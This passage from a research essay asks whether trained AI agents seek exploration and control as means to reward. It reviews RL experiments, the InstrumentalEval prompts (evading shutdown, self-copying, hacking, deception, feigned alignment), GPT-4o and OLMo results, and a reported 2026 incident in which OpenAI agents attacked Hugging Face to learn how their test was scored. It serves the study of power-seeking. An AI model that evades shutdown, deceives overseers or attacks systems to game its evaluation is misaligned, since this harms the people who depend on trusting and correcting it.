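| Shopping on a simulated website | 73.4% | 75.2% | 67.8% | 89.1% |

In MineSweeper and the shopping task, the model trained on linked attempts did worse on its first attempt but much better by its third. We would expect this pattern from an agent that gives up some immediate success to learn something useful. In MineSweeper, the later gains outweighed the early loss even with the discount. The model's average return was about 0.60, compared with 0.54 for ordinary training (ignoring any discount within an attempt).

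Another possible explanation besides better exploration is that the model had practised learning from its failures, which ordinary training didn't teach it to do. In Sokoban, the whole puzzle is visible from the start, so the model probably improved there more by correcting mistakes than by uncovering hidden information. Its notes also mattered. It solved 56.4% of Sokoban puzzles within three attempts when it could read only its notes, compared with 34.8% when it could read only a record of its earlier moves.

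The title's claim that training "induces" exploration is a little strong, too. Jiang and colleagues measured exploration by how much the model's sequences of actions varied, which isn't the same as how much information the model gained. The untrained model's actions varied most, although it rarely succeeded. Ordinary training removed much of this variety, and training on linked attempts removed less.

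The training did carry over to some new tasks. In a text-based simulation of household chores, the researchers trained the model on four kinds of chore and tested it on two others. The model succeeded at cooling an object and putting it away in 81.0% of attempts, compared with 58.1% after ordinary training. It succeeded at finding and placing two objects in 50.2% of attempts, compared with 36.0%. The new chores were similar to the old ones, so this is evidence of a moderately general skill.

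### Means or habit

These agents might explore because it helps them succeed, or they might have picked up a habit of exploring at the start of every task. One way to tell is to remove the benefit of exploring. In the slot-machine example, an agent that explores because it helps should choose the left machine if it has only one round, while an agent with a habit would still try the right one.

In a similar test, DeepMind's agent had only one attempt at a task and scored as well as an agent trained only on single attempts. Its inputs included information about the current attempt and the time, which may have helped it adjust. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the agent might need to explore even within a single attempt.

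Rentschler and Roberts also report that their agent sometimes reached the goal early by chance and then stopped exploring. An agent that sought information only as a means might do the same, though this one may have stopped too soon to find a better route. Neither result suggests that the agents had developed a lasting preference for novelty.

### What language models write about control

Some of the evidence about control comes from asking language models what they would do if they could avoid shutdown or gain influence.

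*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*, a 2025 paper by He and colleagues, introduced a test of this kind called InstrumentalEval. It gives a language model 76 prompts covering six kinds of behaviour: evading shutdown, running copies of itself, hacking computers, hiding unwanted behaviour, deceiving people and pretending to share their aims. Another language model labels each answer according to whether it shows the behaviour.

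*InstrumentalEval*, the documentation for a later version of the test, gives results for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. GPT-4o graded its own answers and found the behaviour in 54% of them, ranging from 95% for evading shutdown to zero for deception. The rate for pretending to share people's aims was 36% in this version and 64% with the original code, a difference of only three answers out of eleven.

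The inconsistency of the scores makes a general tendency to seek control harder to believe in. But it isn't strong evidence against instrumental convergence, which doesn't imply that every means is equally useful in every situation.

The prompts are a bigger problem, because a model that suggests something underhand may simply be answering the question. According to the documentation, they are "designed to elicit" the behaviour. In one example, the model is helping to organise a climate conference that some influential sceptics plan to attend. The prompt asks for its plans, "including any steps you might take that humans may not immediately notice", and then whether it would consider subtle approaches.

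A fairer test would give the model a goal and an opportunity to gain control without suggesting that it take control. *Emergent Instrumental Reasoning Without Explicit Goals*, written during a 2024 research fellowship, acknowledges the objection that worrying behaviour appears mainly when someone tells a model to misbehave, but argues that models can scheme without such instructions.

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested 16 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model, on the same 76 prompts to see how the answers changed during training. The table shows the share of answers in which the grader found the behaviour.

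| Stage of training | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| After learning to imitate example answers | 25.0% |
| After learning from pairs of better and worse answers | 38.2% |
| After 200 steps of RLVR | 46.1% |
| After 800 steps of RLVR | 22.4% |
| Final version | 11.8% |

The final version gave fewer such answers than the first version in the table. The behaviour disappeared on 13 prompts and appeared on three. If training made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. The rate also fell in a larger model from the same family, from 35.5% to 22.4%.

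The exact percentages are less reliable. A second grader agreed with the first on 88% of the final version's answers but on only 55% of the answers at the peak, little more than the 50% expected from coin tosses. The researchers also cut off every response at 1,024 tokens. If later versions used more of those tokens to reason before reaching a plan, the graded responses would have contained fewer plans of any kind.

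Alparslan and colleagues checked whether the wording of the prompts could explain the fall. Whether a prompt sounded harmful, served a good cause or presented people as obstacles accounted for about 15% of the variation in scores. The fall was unchanged after they statistically removed a simple effect of harmful wording. Wording is therefore a less likely explanation, but these results don't show how the model would behave if the prompts didn't invite bad behaviour.

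The fall also isn't strong evidence against instrumental convergence, because RLVR usually gives a model little use for control or information. Avoiding shutdown or copying itself, for example, would do little to help a model solve a mathematics problem. Alparslan and colleagues make a similar point about the limited incentives, and warn against treating their result as proof that RLVR produces safe models.

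A written plan to avoid shutdown is also only weak evidence of what a model would do, like GPT-4o's answer in Thorstad's cancer example.

### How much more this shows than designers' choices

An agent trained only on task reward has no built-in reason to explore, unlike one with a novelty bonus. It could fail to explore, as Duan and colleagues' network partly did with 50 machines. A few such agents that do explore are therefore better evidence for the pursuit claim than many agents with curiosity bonuses.

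Designers still influenced the results, because they gave the agents memory, repeated the tasks and counted rewards across attempts, expecting that exploration would then earn more reward. The experiments therefore show that training can produce agents that seek information when it is useful to them, but not how often real tasks meet these conditions. Many real tasks do seem to meet them, since an assistant that works on the same project for a week can use on Friday what it learned on Monday.

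Agents outside these controlled experiments are harder to interpret. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation organisation METR concluded in August that the agents were trying to understand how their test was scored, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. The agents' training rewards are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether training directly encouraged this kind of behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to check whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour.

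Neither the designers' choices nor the language models' answers are good evidence that agents pursue control without being rewarded for it. Designers rewarded empowerment directly, and the language models were answering InstrumentalEval prompts, which often suggest the behaviour they are meant to detect. The exploration experiments suggest a better test.

Suppose a prize is equally likely to be in any of four rooms. The agent must choose between a left corridor that leads to one room and a right corridor that leads to the other three. After choosing, it sees a sign showing where the prize is, but it can't turn back. The right corridor leads to the prize three times in four, so an agent trained on many layouts like this, with reward only for the prize, should learn to choose the corridor with more rooms.

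The researchers could then put the sign before the fork. If the prize is on the left, an agent that keeps its options open only as a means to the prize will go left. An agent that values options for their own sake, or has just learned a habit of choosing the corridor with more rooms, will go right and lose the prize.
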